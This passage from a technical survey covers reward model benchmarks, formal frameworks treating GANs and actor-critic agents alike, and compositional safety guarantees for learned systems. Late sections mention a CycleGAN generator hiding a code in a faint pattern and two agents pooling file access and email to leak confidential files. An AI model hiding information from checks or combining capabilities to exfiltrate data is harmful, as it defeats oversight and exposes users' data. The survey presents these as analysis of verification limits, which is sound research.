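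Malik and colleagues then compared scores on the new benchmark with results in use. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from one language model, and measured the resulting performance on seven other tests. Its correlation with the benchmark scores was 0.87. Picking from 16 answers is mild optimisation, for which good average accuracy is nearly enough. With the mostly exact evaluator from the start of this section, the bad plan would appear in only 1.6% of searches that compare 16 plans.

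Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a comparable model trained directly on the same preferences reached 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weaker policies. But among the reward models that suited the policy, all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same performance, close to 60.3, so the benchmark score did not predict performance within this range.

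Some reward models with top scores hardly improved the policy. They had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning. The harm was greatest when the starting models differed, and it remained under a weaker penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point. Scores on other accuracy benchmarks didn't reveal these problems either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to follow the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model with their own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

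## Formal models that describe GANs and agents in one language

Discriminators, critics and reward models all score the output of another component, which then learns from the score. One formal model might therefore cover GANs, agents and larger systems, so that a result about one kind of system would apply to the others. Researchers have tried nested optimisation, parametric lenses and open games for this purpose.

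### Nested optimisation

A nested optimisation problem has an outer variable $x$ and an inner variable $y$. The inner component minimises its own loss $f$ for whatever $x$ it faces, and the outer component minimises $F$ given that response:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x F\big(x, y^*(x)\big), \qquad y^*(x) = \arg\min_y f(x,y)$$

Pfau and Vinyals wrote both GANs and actor-critic methods in this form. In their version of a GAN, the discriminator $D$ is the outer component and the generator $G$ the inner one:

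$$F(D,G) = -\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))], \qquad f(D,G) = -\mathbb{E}_z[\log D(G(z))]$$

In an actor-critic method, the critic $Q$ is the outer component and the actor is the inner one. The critic's output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. The critic's loss $F$ measures how far $Q(s,a)$ is from $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, averaged over the states the actor visits and the actions it takes. The actor's loss $f$ is the negative of the critic's average estimate for the actor's first action.

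As written, both problems have bad solutions. In the GAN, let $m$ be the discriminator's highest output. The generator's best response is to make only images that score $m$, so the discriminator's loss is at least $-\log m - \log(1-m)$. This bound is smallest at $m = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere achieves it. Every generator then does equally well against this discriminator, including one that always produces the same photograph.

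In an actor-critic example, a one-step task has two actions with rewards of 1 and 5, which the critic estimates as 1 and 0. The actor always takes the first action, so the critic's wrong estimate for the second never adds to its loss. The critic's loss is therefore zero, its minimum, although the actor receives a reward of 1 instead of 5.

The inner component, whether a GAN's generator or an agent's actor, may settle on too few outputs. Pfau and Vinyals also compare generators that lose variety to actors that explore too little. For GANs, reversing the nesting removes the bad solutions in theory, because the ideal generator reproduces the data if the discriminator always gives its best response. Training approximates one nesting or the other depending on which network learns faster.

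Only some actor-critic methods closely resemble GANs. In deterministic policy gradient methods, the actor follows the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, as a generator follows the discriminator's gradient. In other actor-critic methods, the critic only supplies a baseline, which the training program subtracts from the observed reward to reduce noise. Even a poor baseline leaves the actor's updates correct on average, so errors in the critic do much less harm.

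### A GAN as an actor-critic method

Pfau and Vinyals also constructed a decision problem in which an actor-critic method becomes a GAN. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either this image or a real one. The reward is 1 for the real image and 0 for the actor's, and nothing carries over to the next round.

The match with a GAN requires four adjustments:

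- The actor must be blind to the state. Otherwise it could copy a real image straight to its output.
- The critic must minimise cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, instead of squared error.
- The gradient that reaches the actor must include a scaling factor from this loss.
- The actor must not update when the environment shows a real image.

There is no next state, so the critic only has to predict the reward for the image on display. If the environment shows real and generated images equally often, its average loss is

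$$-\mathbb{E}\big[r\log Q + (1-r)\log(1-Q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}F(D,G) \quad \text{with } Q = D$$

The critic's estimate is therefore the discriminator's probability that an image is real. The scaling factor is $1/(1-D)$ for the original generator loss and $1/D$ for the usual alternative. For an obvious fake with $D = 0.01$, the first factor is about 1 and the second is 100, so the alternative gives a stronger gradient early in training.

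This construction explains why the two networks work against each other, although an actor and a critic normally don't. A coin toss determines the reward, so the actor cannot affect it. The true policy gradient is always zero and the average reward is always ½. But the critic learns only from examples, which don't show which features cause the reward and which merely accompany it (a distinction that causal models of agents make explicit).

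Suppose 80% of real images and 20% of generated ones are bright. The best critic gives bright images a value of 0.8 and dark ones 0.2, so the actor learns to make more bright images. If all its images become bright, the best critic's values change to 0.44 for bright images and 1 for dark ones, and training then pushes the actor toward dark images. Both values are ½ only when 80% of the actor's images are bright, although the average reward is ½ in every case.

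The actor here resembles a policy that exploits errors in a reward model, but the critic keeps learning and lowers the value of whatever the actor has just moved towards. An agent that can observe the full state has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas the blind actor has to randomise to match the variety of real images.

### Which training methods carried over

If the correspondence is useful, methods that stabilise one kind of system should often help the other. Pfau and Vinyals compiled a table of nine such methods. In the table, "No" means that nobody had shown an improvement as of 2016.

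| Method | What it does | GANs | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Pauses one network's learning when it gets too far ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch | Yes | Yes |
| Label smoothing | Replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme ones | Yes | No |
| Historical averaging | Penalises weights that move far from their past average | Yes | No |
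| Minibatch discrimination | Lets the discriminator judge a whole batch, so it can detect repeated images | Yes | No |
| Replay buffer | Trains the critic on stored past outputs too | No | Yes |
| Entropy regularisation | Rewards the actor for varied actions | No | Yes |
| Compatible critic | Restricts the critic to a form that keeps the policy gradient correct on average | No | Yes |
| Target network | Computes the critic's targets from a delayed copy | Not applicable | Yes |

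Only two of the nine techniques had worked in both GANs and actor-critic methods, and neither is strong evidence for the correspondence. Batch normalisation helps many kinds of network, and the evidence that freezing works in actor-critic methods was a personal communication.

The correspondence is more useful for ruling methods out. A target network stabilises training targets that include the critic's own estimate of the next state's value. The GAN's decision problem has no next state, so it has no such targets to stabilise. A compatible critic gives the actor the true policy gradient, which is zero in this problem, so the generator would learn nothing. Pfau and Vinyals therefore prefer an adversarial GAN to a compatible one.

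They also tried a replay buffer of earlier generated images to keep the discriminator from fitting the current generator too closely, but even on simple distributions the generator did not end up producing correct samples. They don't explain why, but their decision problem suggests a reason. The correct value of an image in the GAN depends on how often the current generator makes it, so old examples can go out of date, which doesn't happen in ordinary reinforcement learning.

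In the bright and dark image example, suppose half the buffer comes from an earlier generator that made 20% bright images and half from the current one, which has reached the correct 80%. The buffer is then 50% bright, so the best discriminator gives bright images 0.62 and dark ones 0.29. The generator therefore keeps increasing its share of bright images and overshoots 80%. The overshoot could still die out as newer images fill the buffer, so this may not be the whole explanation.

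Some systems combine GANs with actor-critic methods. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. Pfau and Vinyals cite work by Ho and Ermon that puts this problem in nearly the same form as a GAN, with a policy in place of the generator. If an actor-critic method trains that policy, the system has three levels of optimisation instead of two. A formal language for such systems must be able to describe any number of components and connections.

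### Parametric lenses

Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, proposed a language of this kind. It uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. Its basic unit is the parametric lens, a component with a forward map and a backward map:

$$f: P \times A \to B, \qquad f^*: P \times A \times B' \to P' \times A'$$

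The forward map takes weights from $P$ and an input from $A$ and returns an output in $B$. The backward map takes the same weights and input, plus a requested change in the output, and returns the corresponding changes in the weights and the input. Primes mark changes. For a neural network, backpropagation computes the backward map.

Suppose a second lens $g$ takes $f$'s output $b$ as its input. The forward maps run in order, $f$ and then $g$. The backward maps run in reverse order. First $g^*$ turns a change in the final output into changes in $g$'s weights and in $b$, and then $f^*$ turns the change in $b$ into changes in $f$'s weights and input. This is the chain rule of calculus. Each lens needs only the values that pass along its own connections.

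The loss and the learning rate are lenses too. The loss compares the output with the correct answer, and the learning rate ends the chain and supplies the number that starts the backward pass. An optimiser is a lens attached to the weights' connection. Plain gradient descent passes the weights $p$ forward unchanged and uses the change $p'$ from the backward pass to compute the new weights $p - p'$.

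Take two components that each multiply their input by a single weight, with weights 2 and 5. The input 3 becomes 6 and then 30, while the correct answer is 28. With squared error (halved, as usual) and a learning rate of 0.001, the backward pass goes as follows:

| Where | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.001 × (30 − 28) | 0.002 |
| Second weight | 6 × 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Output of the first component | 5 × 0.002 | 0.010 |
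| First weight | 3 × 0.010 | 0.030 |

The new weights are 1.97 and 4.988, and the output for the same input falls to about 29.48.

More complex optimisers fit the same pattern. Adam stores its running averages as additional state. Nesterov momentum uses past updates to estimate where the weights are heading, and its forward map sends these look-ahead weights to the network instead of the current ones.

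The same lenses describe both training a network and searching for an input that a frozen network scores highly. The only difference is whether the optimiser changes the weights or the input. In deep dreaming, for example, the program keeps a classifier's weights fixed and changes a photograph of a landscape step by step to raise the score for "cat".

The language corrects a flaw in an earlier categorical model by Fong and others, which required a certain derivative of the loss to be invertible. Cruttwell and colleagues object that nobody had justified this condition and that practitioners don't impose it. They also wrote a Python library for building networks by composing lenses. On the MNIST digits, its accuracy was comparable to that of Keras, a standard library. This result shows that the composition rules are implemented correctly but doesn't test any prediction about how training will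 turn out.

### A GAN built from lenses

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier work by constructing the Wasserstein GAN. In this variant, the discriminator $d$ gives each image a score, and a lower score means the image is more realistic. The lenses form two parallel tracks. In one, the generator $g$ turns noise $z$ into an image that goes to the discriminator, while in the other a real image $x_r$ goes there directly.

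The discriminator therefore appears twice. Both copies must have the same weights $q$, so a copying step sends $q$ to both tracks. In the backward pass, copying becomes addition, so the change in $q$ is the sum of the changes from the two tracks. Labels of 1 for generated images and $-1$ for real ones make the loss equal to the discriminator's output for the generated image minus its output for the real one.

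Both networks receive gradients of this one loss. The generator's optimiser subtracts its gradient and the discriminator's adds it:

$$p \leftarrow p - \alpha\,\nabla_p\, d(g(z)), \qquad q \leftarrow q + \alpha\,\big(\nabla_q\, d(g(z)) - \nabla_q\, d(x_r)\big)$$

The reversed sign is the only source of conflict between the two networks. The language also covers circuits that work with bits instead of real numbers, but adding and subtracting bits are the same operation, so one can't build a GAN from these circuits.

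The two optimisers run in parallel without exchanging information. In some other GAN training methods, the update for one network can't be separated from the update for the other. Cruttwell and colleagues mention competitive gradient descent as an example.

The Dirac-GAN from earlier shows what the language leaves open. With generator output $\theta$ and discriminator cost $\psi x$, composing the lenses gives

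$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\theta$$

This is the $xy$ game with simultaneous updates, which converges only if we add a suitable gradient penalty. The rules of composition give the exact update with or without the penalty, but they don't distinguish the stable version from the unstable one.

To find out, we have to apply the eigenvalue test to the composed update. Without the penalty, its matrix of derivatives is

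$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\alpha \\ \alpha & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Testing each network against a frozen partner would show only the two diagonal entries, both equal to 1, which suggest that errors neither grow nor shrink. The other entries, which cause the rotation, come from the connections between the networks. If we know the lenses' maps as functions, the lenses give us enough information to run the test, but the test applies only to the assembled system.

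Cruttwell and colleagues also describe a whole training run as the update composed with itself repeatedly. For a deep network, computing this composition means running the training. They acknowledge that researchers are still studying the complex dynamics of GANs.

The wiring leaves out some features of practical GANs. In the usual version of the original GAN, the generator's and discriminator's losses are not exact negatives of each other, so one shared loss with a reversed sign can't represent both. A Wasserstein GAN needs a limit on how steep the discriminator can be, and an earlier version of this construction explicitly omits this limit.

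### Selection functions and open games

Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues developed that earlier version in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021). They use "cybernetic" for processes that exchange information in both directions with an environment and with a controller. The controller is an optimiser in a neural network and a player in a game. They describe the player's goals with a selection function.

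A context $k$ gives the outcome of every choice open to the player. The selection function lists the choices that the player accepts in each context. For example, a player who maximises a payoff accepts $x$ if $k(x) \ge k(x')$ for every alternative $x'$. (Because a player may accept several choices or none, the exact term is selection relation.)

The Nash product combines two players. It accepts a pair $(x,y)$ if the first player accepts $x$ in the context that $y$ creates, and the second accepts $y$ in the context that $x$ creates. If both players maximise their own payoffs, the accepted pairs are the Nash equilibria.

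Lists of the choices each player accepts are not enough to predict the whole game if they leave out the contexts. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each wants either to match the other or to differ. Every player in the table below accepts left in one context and right in the other, so the lists are the same in all three games.

| First player wants to | Second player wants to | Equilibria |
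|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Both left, or both right |
| Match | Differ | None |
| Differ | Differ | Left and right, or right and left |

If each player is described by its full response to the other's choice, the Nash product finds all the equilibria, but that description can be very large. A player with 10 options, each of which can turn out well or badly, faces 1,024 possible contexts, and a player with 100 options faces about $10^{30}$. A short rule such as "maximise the payoff" covers them all, but a network that learns by gradient descent doesn't follow that rule exactly.

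Even a complete list of equilibria can mispredict where training converges. The origin of the $xy$ game is an equilibrium under the Nash product, but simultaneous gradient descent moves away from it. In the earlier game with weights $a$ and $b$, training converges to the origin if $b$ learns fast enough, even though the Nash product doesn't include that point.

Capucci and colleagues developed their approach partly to repair open games, which Ghani, Hedges and others had introduced. An open game is a piece of a game that connects to other pieces as a lens does. It has one rule for play and another that gives its equilibria in each context. Capucci and colleagues object that open games do not distinguish an agent from a decision, which causes trouble when one agent makes several decisions. Their version separates the game's structure from the players who control it.

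They demonstrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a typical version, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two independent players both defect, because each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. A single player who makes both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs cooperates twice, for a total of 6, where the other outcomes total 5 or 2. The two solutions share no moves, even though the available moves and payoffs are the same.

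The discriminator in the GAN is likewise one player with two roles. If its two copies had separate weights, one could give every image a very high score and the other a very low one, and neither would have to tell real images from generated ones. Because the copies share weights, the discriminator has to make this distinction.

### When best responses do combine

*Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (Smithe, 2021) identifies a class of open games in which the best response of the whole follows from the best responses of the parts. In these games, each component uses Bayes' rule to infer a hidden cause from what it observes. If a cause $Z$ affects $Y$ and $Y$ affects $X$, inferring $Y$ from $X$ and then $Z$ from $Y$ gives the same result as inferring $Z$ from $X$ directly.

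Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.2. It overheats with probability 0.9 if it has the fault and 0.1 otherwise, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if it overheats and 0.1 otherwise. The overall probability of overheating is 0.26, and an alarm raises it to about 0.74. The probability of a fault is 0.69 if the machine overheats and 0.03 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 0.74 and 0.26, the probabilities that the machine did and didn't overheat given the alarm, gives a 0.52 probability of a fault after an alarm, which matches a direct calculation.

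The component that infers overheating must start from the correct prior probability, 0.26, which depends on the rest of the machine. If an engineer had built it for machines that overheat half the time, it would return 0.89 after an alarm, and the final estimate would be 0.62. Here too, the description of the part has to include its response to every context, in this case every prior.

The composition result holds for exact inference with fixed forward models. In that setting, neither component's learning changes what the other should infer, so the conflict that drives a GAN is absent. The result doesn't cover variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data, because their forward model changes during training and their inference is usually approximate.

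### Adding dynamics

Smithe also objects that open games have no dynamics, so they don't describe how the players reach their choices. He therefore pairs each game with a dynamical system that carries it out, and requires the combined system to have a fixed point that corresponds to an equilibrium of the game. This doesn't guarantee that the system moves towards that point. Smithe restricts most of the analysis to single systems in an unchanging context and leaves interacting systems, the case that matters for co-trained networks, to future work.

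*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) announces a more general research programme, which is still in progress. Active inference is a theory in which an agent has a model of how its sense data arise and acts to make the data match its expectations. The programme gives each agent an explicit interface that can change with its state. For example, the actions available to a software agent may depend on its mode. Agents can also manage other agents or alter their own structure. Smithe hopes these interfaces will let engineers check policies formally before they run, as they do with contracts between software components.

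It also notes that any two separate systems can be combined into a joint system, but not every joint system can be split into separate ones. Suppose a device tosses one hidden coin and shows the result on two displays. Tested separately, the displays would look the same as two independent fair coins. Only someone who watched both together would find that they always agree.

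## Guarantees that carry over from components to the whole system

Lenses and open games give exact results for a whole system only if engineers know every component exactly, and they seldom know a learned component that well. They may still be able to show something more limited, for example that a policy reaches the door at least 95% of the time from any starting position in a given set. A contract states a guarantee of this kind, along with the assumptions the component's inputs must meet for the guarantee to hold.

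### Assume-guarantee reasoning

*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the established way to combine contracts. An engineer verifies that component A guarantees a property $p$ if its surroundings guarantee $q$, and that component B guarantees $q$ if its surroundings guarantee $p$. When the engineer connects A and B, each becomes the other's surroundings, and both properties hold under certain technical conditions.

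These conditions have to rule out circular arguments. Suppose two components feed each other, and each guarantees a safe output whenever its input is safe. Both outputs can then be unsafe from the start without either component breaking its contract. To avoid this, each component must guarantee a safe first output unconditionally, and a safe output at every later step as long as its input was safe up to the step before. Safety at the first step then implies safety at the second, and so on.

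### Three policies in a row

Chains are simpler because they contain no circle. Suppose a robot has to cross three rooms and uses a separate frozen policy for each. The policies succeed with probabilities of at least 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, and each ends where the next may start. The robot then crosses all three rooms with probability at least

$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 \approx 0.90$$

This doesn't require the policies to fail independently, because the 0.95 figure holds from every permitted starting position in the second room, including whichever one the first policy reaches.

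An average of 0.95 would not be enough. If the second policy succeeds every time from the left side of the doorway and 90% of the time from the right, it averages 0.95 in a test that starts from each side equally often. But if the first policy always ends on the right, the robot's chance of crossing all three rooms is only 0.86.

The contract also fails if a policy ends outside the starting positions tested for the next policy, because that policy's behavior from there is unknown. The table gives the success probability that the contracts still guarantee.

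| First policy | Guaranteed success of the chain |
|---|---|
| Succeeds 98% of the time, always ends in a tested position | 0.90 |
| Succeeds 98% of the time, but 10% of its successes end elsewhere | 0.81 |
| Retrained to succeed 99% of the time, but 20% of its successes end elsewhere | 0.73 |
| Always ends elsewhere | 0 |

Retraining improved the first policy's score but weakened the guarantee for the chain. If the retrained policy still meets its old contract, including the requirement on where it ends, the other two policies need no new tests.

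In a long chain, each policy must be very reliable. If twenty policies each succeed 95% of the time, the chain is guaranteed to succeed only 36% of the time. To guarantee 95% for the chain, each policy would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

### Predicting an agent from its sub-policies

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) used this arithmetic to build agents. Their main test was a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava. The agent had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava counted as failure. They divided the task among twelve sub-policies and gave each one a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. The exit states of one sub-policy must lie either entirely inside another's entry states or entirely outside them, so the agent has the same choice of sub-policies whichever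 exit state it reaches.

A higher-level model treats each sub-policy $c$ as a single move that leads to the next junction with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state with probability $1 - p_c$. Neary and colleagues proved that if each sub-policy $c$ succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from every one of its entry states, the real agent reaches the goal at least as often as the model predicts.

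The calculation can also be run in reverse, with an optimiser starting from the required 0.95 and finding sufficient success probabilities for the sub-policies. The program then trains whichever sub-policy is furthest below its target. In a version of the labyrinth where each action had a 10% chance of going wrong, the program first chose a short route past the lava. It set a target of 0.97 for one of the lava rooms, but that room's sub-policy reached only 0.88 before using up its training budget. The program then switched to a longer route of five sub-policies that avoids the lava, with a target of 0.99 for each ($0.99^5 \approx 0.951$), and met the requirement. When the agent received only images of its immediate surroundings, the same lava-room sub-policy reached 0.94. The model predicted a success probability of 0.91 for the short route, so the program again switched to the longer one.

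Neary and colleagues report that the predicted success of the whole agent closely followed its measured success throughout training, but they only plot the two as curves and do not quantify the error. They also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. In the fourth, the program found a route made entirely of sub-policies trained in the other three and predicted, before the agent had taken a step there, that the route would meet the requirement.

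The predictions are less certain than the theorem suggests. The theorem requires each sub-policy's lowest success probability over all entry states, but the experiments estimated it from 300 runs that started in randomly chosen entry states. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), the earlier conference version, suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. At 95% confidence and 300 runs, this lowers each estimate by seven percentage points, so five sub-policies measured at 0.99 would guarantee only about 0.66 together. A sharper binomial calculation gives about 0.88, still below the required 0.95. The curves are therefore good evidence that the method predicts well in these labyrinths, but they don't prove that the agent meets its requirement.

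The method avoids the difficulties of co-training because the designers fix the boundaries in advance, so each sub-policy practises from its own entry states, whatever the others have learned. Knowing the boundaries also speeds up training. The agent needed fewer than two million steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because the single policy wasn't given the boundaries.

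### An error table in place of a network

In the labyrinth, control passes from each sub-policy to the next only once, whereas a camera, a neural network and a controller in a loop affect each other at every step, so a small error can grow. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies such a loop in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The controller steers based on these estimates, and the camera takes the next image from the new position.

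No one has a formula for what the camera will record in every kind of light and weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured errors. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images taken from known positions, sorted its estimates into five classes of distance and three of heading, and counted each kind of mistake. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Network's output: straight | Left | Right |
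|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Together with the controller and a simple model of how the aircraft moves, the tables form a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A model checker, a program that analyses such chains, can compute how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees from its direction. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second, whatever the size of the network.

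The chance of failure within the first two steps can be calculated by hand. If the aircraft is on the line and heading straight, the network's errors give the controller a 39% chance of making an unnecessary turn, including a 27% chance of turning right. After a right turn, the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The chance of this failure within two steps is therefore about 1%. This figure can't be calculated from the network's accuracy alone (62% for distance and 70% for heading), because it also depends on which mistakes the controller can correct in time.

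Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check that uses the activity of TaxiNet's neurons to detect images the network probably gets wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after several images in a row fail. About 82% of the test images passed, and heading accuracy among those was 76%. The check lowered the computed probability of both kinds of system failure.

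The calculation assumes that the images at successive steps are independent draws from the same distribution as the test images. On a real taxiway, errors are likely to persist. Glare that spoils one image, for example, will probably spoil the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) examines one such source of error by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. The paper also computes the worst-case probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and heading straight.

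| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled table, light drawn afresh at each step | 30.7% |

The pooled table overstates the system's danger by a factor of ten in bright light and greatly understates it in the dark. A contract based on measured errors therefore has to specify the conditions under which the engineers measured them.

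Watson and colleagues also proved a product rule like the one for the robot's three rooms. If the aircraft always ends one stretch in a condition that the next one's contract permits, the chance of getting through both is at least the product of the chances of getting through each. If a single condition holds before and after every kind of stretch, the rule covers any order of bright and dark stretches, even if it isn't known in advance, but the bound is looser.

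The entries in the tables are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals that account for this, but could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

### Passivity

All these guarantees are for components that have stopped learning. Passivity, a property from control theory, also covers some pairs of components that learn from each other.

Let a component have an input $u$ and an output $y$, which are lists of numbers of equal length. It is passive if we can assign it a stored energy $S \ge 0$ that never grows faster than the input supplies energy:

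$$S' \le u \cdot y$$

A spring or an electrical resistor is passive, because it can store energy or turn it into heat but can't produce any. Now connect two passive components so that the first receives $-y_2$ and the second receives $y_1$. Their total energy changes at the rate

$$S_1' + S_2' \le -y_2 \cdot y_1 + y_1 \cdot y_2 = 0$$

The total can't grow, whatever the components contain. If the pair also has outside inputs, it is itself passive, so we can connect it to a third component in the same way.

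The two learners in the $xy$ game form such a pair. The $x$ learner receives $-y$ and follows $x' = -y$, and the $y$ learner receives $x$ and follows $y' = x$. With energies of $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, both are passive and neither loses energy, so they follow a circle. Damping makes the $y$ learner lose energy at the rate $\gamma y^2$, and the pair settles. If a learner has learning rate $\alpha$, dividing its energy by $\alpha$ restores the balance, so the damped pair settles at every timescale ratio. For the same reason, the Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty is stable near its solution at every ratio.

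Passivity is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the earlier game with weights $a$ and $b$, the $a$ learner diverges when $b$ is frozen, so it can't be passive, yet the pair converges if $b$ learns fast enough. The guarantee also assumes infinitely small steps, so it doesn't prevent simultaneous updates from spiraling outward in the $xy$ game.

In games with many possible actions, we can treat the players' learning rules as one component and the payoffs as the other. The learning rules turn payoffs into strategies, and the game turns strategies into payoffs. Let $F(x)$ list the payoffs of all actions when the players use the strategies $x$. In a monotone game, any two sets of strategies $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ satisfy

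$$(x - \tilde{x}) \cdot \big(F(x) - F(\tilde{x})\big) \le 0$$

Such a game acts as a passive component connected to the learners. We can therefore check each learning rule and each game once, without analysing every combination.

Rock-paper-scissors is monotone. Suppose each player raises an action's probability in proportion to that probability and to how far the action's payoff exceeds the player's average. The energy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium strategy to the current one. Under this rule alone, the energy stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium, where each action has probability ⅓, and never reach it. If both also drift slowly towards equal probabilities, the energy falls and they settle at the equilibrium. In other games, the same drift can move the resting point away from the equilibrium. Deep GANs are generally not monotone in their weights,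 so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

Rushby argues that combining the properties of components works well for properties that have to hold most of the time, such as a laptop not locking up, but less well for those that must hold all the time, such as a car's brakes working. When a property that must always hold fails, investigators usually find that components interacted in a way nobody expected. For this reason, he writes, regulators examine only complete systems, and the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes and engines. By this standard, the success of a labyrinth agent that succeeds 95% of the time is a property that holds most of the time.

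Some unexpected interactions happen through a pathway that nobody had considered. In older aircraft, the autopilot had its own computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. In modern aircraft, many functions share computers and networks, so engineers use partitioning, which isolates each function as if it had its own computer and lets them add a component without disturbing existing ones.

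Other interactions use a known pathway in an unexpected way. In CycleGAN, for example, the designers intended the map to pass from one generator to the other, but they didn't intend it to carry a hidden code in a faint pattern. Partitioning can't prevent this, because the pathway has to stay open. Contracts could prevent it, but Rushby points out that teams who develop components without knowing about each other would need luck or unusual foresight to choose matching assumptions and guarantees.

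Engineers can search for missing assumptions automatically. Rushby demonstrates this with two identical processors that compute the same function $f$ of an input $x$. A checker forwards the result only if the two agree. Both processors could fail in the same way, but a model checker also found a case in which both work perfectly and a faulty distributor sends them different wrong inputs, $y$ and $z$, for which $f(y) = f(z)$. The results agree, so the checker forwards a wrong answer. Comparing the inputs as well prevents this error, unless the distributor sends the same wrong input to both processors. An analysis that used $f(x) = x + 1$ as a stand-in would have missed this case, because that function never gives the same result for two different inputs.

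In 2011, Rushby considered compositional guarantees of safety generally infeasible, but he presented them as a research goal.

### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), a preprint about systems of AI agents, makes a stronger claim. It describes a system by a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which adds a new capability once certain others are all present. A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. The theorem states that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined.

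The proof uses three capabilities, A, B and F, and one rule, which is that A and B together yield F. F is forbidden. An agent with only A or only B can't reach F, but a team with both can. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential files but have no outside connection, while another can send emails but can't open the files. If they can exchange messages, they can leak the files. The rule must require both capabilities. If every rule required only one, a single member could reach any result that the team could.

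This result is correct and elementary. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical fact isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. The result refutes the general claim that agents which are safe alone are safe together, but it doesn't support the preprint's broader conclusion that validating components separately can never give a formal guarantee for the system. The theorem considers only the verdict that each agent is safe. An engineer who also knows each agent's capabilities and the rule can predict the danger without running the team, and Spera gives a fast procedure for doing so. A contract could also keep the email agent from receiving confidential text. The problem Rushby describes is harder, because the procedure can't find a dangerous combination that is missing from the list of rules.

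The preprint's empirical figures add little to the argument because they measure how often ordinary tasks have joint requirements, not how often safe agents become dangerous together. The preprint reports that 42.6% of 900 real multi-tool task records from two datasets contain a step that needs several earlier results at once. This total is consistent with the rates for the two datasets, 47.4% of 500 records and 36.5% of 400, which make 383 records. Results for two further datasets are still pending.

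A second experiment compared planning programs. An ordinary workflow planner started steps before all their requirements were met in 38.2% of cases. Spera's planner never did, which follows from its design, as the preprint acknowledges. The 38.2% figure is hard to interpret because the preprint describes the test as covering 280 ToolBench records with joint requirements, but its percentages imply that ToolBench had only 237. The stated confidence interval, 33.4% to 43.1%, is also narrower than 280 cases would give.

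Two of the further theorems appear to be wrong, though the main one doesn't depend on them. The first is that each added capability brings diminishing returns. But in the three-capability example, adding A to nothing yields one capability, while adding A to B yields two, A and F. The second is that deciding whether a set is a smallest unsafe one is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. Spera's procedure can decide this quickly by testing the set once and then again with each member left out.

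## Agents assembled from language models

The file reader and the email agent in Spera's example form a small compound AI system, meaning a system that combines several model calls, tools or other parts to do one task. Larger systems often have a planner, which splits a request into subtasks, and workers, which carry them out with tools such as web search. A checker reviews the results, and a memory stores what later steps will need. The planner, workers and checker may all be copies of one frozen language model with different prompts, so developers can build such a system without training anything.

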